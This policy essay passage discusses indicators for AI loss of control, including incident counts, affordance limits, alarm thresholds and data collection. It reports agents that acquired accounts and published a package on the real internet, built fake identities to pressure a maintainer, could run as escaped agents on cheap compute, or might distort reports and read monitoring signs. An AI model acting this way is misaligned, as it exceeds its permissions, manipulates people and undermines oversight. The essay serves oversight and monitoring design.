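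The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects the first kind of evidence, transcripts from users, through its Loss of Control Observatory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the approach in *Scheming in the wild*. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, they found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number rose 4.9-fold over that period. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 incidents for July 2026, 94% more than in June, and a total of 1,664 by August.

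The increase is worrying but hard to interpret. More people were using AI agents, and news of the Hugging Face break-in in July may have led more users to post about odd behaviour. The 698 incidents are about one in 260 of the transcripts, but this isn't the rate of AI misbehaviour, because people are more likely to share a conversation if something strange happened in it. The observatory would also learn little about a warehouse robot or a grid controller, because few people post conversations with them. A similar collection for machines would need reports from the staff who work beside them.

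### What an AI can reach and what it may do

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), suggests a way to decide which AI systems need the closest attention without scoring them. The first step is to sort their deployment contexts into high-stakes and other contexts. The second is to check what each system can reach and what it is allowed to do there.

A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and would probably spread before people could respond. The playbook's main examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The task matters as well as the setting, so an AI that helps select military targets is in a high-stakes context, but one that transcribes old military documents isn't. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

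The playbook defines an AI's affordances as the resources it can reach, such as an internet connection or a file system, and its permissions as the actions it may take through them. The owner should ask whether the AI needs each one for its task and what harm it would make possible. In the playbook's worked example, an email assistant loses internet access because the user can supply the information it needs, and it loses permission to delete messages because archiving them is enough.

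The dashboard should show both the capacity AI controls and the capacity it can reach. Suppose an AI in a control room is connected to switches that carry 5,000 MW but is only permitted to read their positions. It controls none of that capacity, yet an engineer could give it control of all 5,000 MW in a minute by changing one setting. The capacity AI can reach is therefore a leading indicator of the capacity it controls. Cutting the connection is a stronger safeguard than withdrawing permission because it would take longer to reverse.

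### How much time a warning needs

Suppose AI controls 2% of an essential function and its share doubles every year. The share passes 50% after log₂(50 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.6 years, but it looks harmless for most of that time, reaching only 16% after three years. Growth must slow as the share approaches 100%, but by then a warning would be too late.

Publication delays use up much of this time. The IFR published its robot figures for 2025 in September 2026, about nine months after the year ended. A share that doubles every year and was 15% at the end of 2025 would have reached about 25% by then. On the day before the next annual release, when 15% was still the latest published figure, the true share would be just over 50%.

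People also need time to respond. A simple formula gives the published figure at which they should start:

Alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^((age of the data + time needed to respond) ÷ doubling time)

If the danger level is 50%, the data may be 21 months old, and training enough people to run the function by hand takes two years, the alarm level is 50% ÷ 2^3.75, or about 3.7%. Few governments would treat 3.7% as an emergency. With quarterly figures published a month after each quarter ends, the data would be at most about four months old, and the alarm level would rise to about 10%. Faster data would let a government wait for better evidence before spending the money.

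An alarm level this low will produce false alarms, because many quantities double for a year or two and then stop doubling. The cost of a false alarm depends on the response. Training extra grid operators is fairly cheap and would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, whereas banning AI from the grid could be very expensive. Governments should therefore use low alarm levels for cheap precautions and demand stronger evidence for expensive ones.

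Even quarterly figures would miss a sudden jump. If a company could switch 50,000 machines from fixed programs to AI control with an overnight update, regulators would need to know beforehand.

### Power without robots

The most serious objection to all these indicators is that AI could become powerful without controlling any machines, by hacking, earning money, persuading people or recruiting human helpers. Karnofsky made this point about hidden AI systems in 2022, and AI agents have since tried several of these methods on a small scale.

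The Institute for Security and Technology describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise in a simulated environment, but an error had left it connected to the real internet. To publish a software package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email service instead. The package ran on 15 real computers. The UK AI Security Institute ran another test in which an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

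No robots were involved, and the agents were trying to complete tasks rather than gain power. An escaped agent might not need much money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one could run on about $75 of computing a day, or roughly $27,000 a year, which would be hard to notice among ordinary payments.

Physical capacity still affects how much an AI could gain in these ways. If it hacked every AI-controlled power station in Country A, people would soon have most of their electricity back. In Country B, the same attack would give it control of most of the supply, and nobody could take over in time. Money and helpers are also more dangerous where a handful of people can direct a large drone force.

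An AI that won over a president or a general could command an army whose weapons all count as human-controlled, so the figures for AI-controlled capacity would stay low. High readings can therefore justify a warning, but governments would still need to watch for manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources even when readings are low.

### Secrecy, gaming and the missing threshold

Military secrecy leaves a large gap in any public total. In Country A, if AI controls 40% of the three civilian functions and the military figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the equally weighted average of all four lies between 30% and 55%. Publishing that range would be more honest than leaving the armed forces out. Legislators can see figures that the public can't, as with the reports on autonomous weapons that US law requires the Pentagon to send to Congress. They could check a confidential count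 against a limit and announce only whether the armed forces had stayed within it.

Publishing a target encourages people to game it. If a regulator limits the battery capacity that AI may run without human approval, for example, a utility could meet the limit by paying someone to click "approve" every four seconds, whatever the AI recommended. Inspectors can make this harder by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the person approves. Bollinger and colleagues also suggest publishing the general method of monitoring but sharing the detailed warning signs only with trusted specialists, because a capable AI could read the signs if they were published.

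An AI could also distort the figures if companies use it to prepare their reports. Regulators should therefore compare the reports with evidence the AI doesn't produce, such as payrolls, visits to control rooms and readings from separate meters.

Finally, there may be no exact threshold. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, and Stix and colleagues say they don't know when society will become vulnerable to it. A government can still set a limit well below the danger level, just as engineers set a weight limit for a bridge without knowing the exact weight at which it would collapse. When AI's share grows fast, even a wide range of possible thresholds spans a short time. If the danger level could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and AI's share doubles every year, it would take only about 15 months to go from the lowest to the highest. A government that prepared for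 30% would be at most 15 months early, which seems acceptable to avoid being late.

### Who could collect what

No single organisation has the access or the legal power to collect everything, but several already collect something close to what is needed.

| Who | What they could collect | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators of power, water and ports | Capacity in each mode of operation, AI permissions and the results of drills | New York's inventory of AI in utilities |
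| Vehicle and robot regulators | Machines in use, interventions per hour, the AI model and the time needed to stop the fleet | California's reports on self-driving cars |
| Statistical offices | Surveys of what directs a sample of factory robots | The 2021 US survey of manufacturing plants |
| Legislators who oversee defence | Numbers of autonomous weapons, and of people needed to use them | The Pentagon's reports on weapons it has approved |
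| AI developers | Unauthorised actions by their models, and the number of machines that run each model | Voluntary reports of incidents |
| Independent researchers | Procurement records and reports from users | The Loss of Control Observatory |

Bollinger and colleagues want governments to make AI incident reporting compulsory, as it is in aviation and nuclear power. They also propose an international monitoring organisation, independent of the companies it monitors. It would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years. Because it would have no legal power to demand data, it would be better suited to combining national figures than to collecting them.

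Compulsory fleet reporting would probably add the most, since no country seems to know how many machines each company could change with one update. A law could require monthly reports from any company that can change the software on more than, say, 1,000 robots, vehicles or drones. Each report would give the number of machines in use, the share that AI controls, the model and version, the interventions per hour, and how long the company took to stop a sample of the machines. The company would also have to give notice before moving a large group of machines to AI control. Regulators could keep each company's figures confidential and publish totals for each function and the largest share that depends on one model.

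A limit of 1,000 machines would leave a gap if hundreds of small companies used the same AI. AI developers could fill it by reporting how many machines their customers run on each model. They couldn't count machines running models that anyone can download, so the regulator would still have to ask the owners of those machines.
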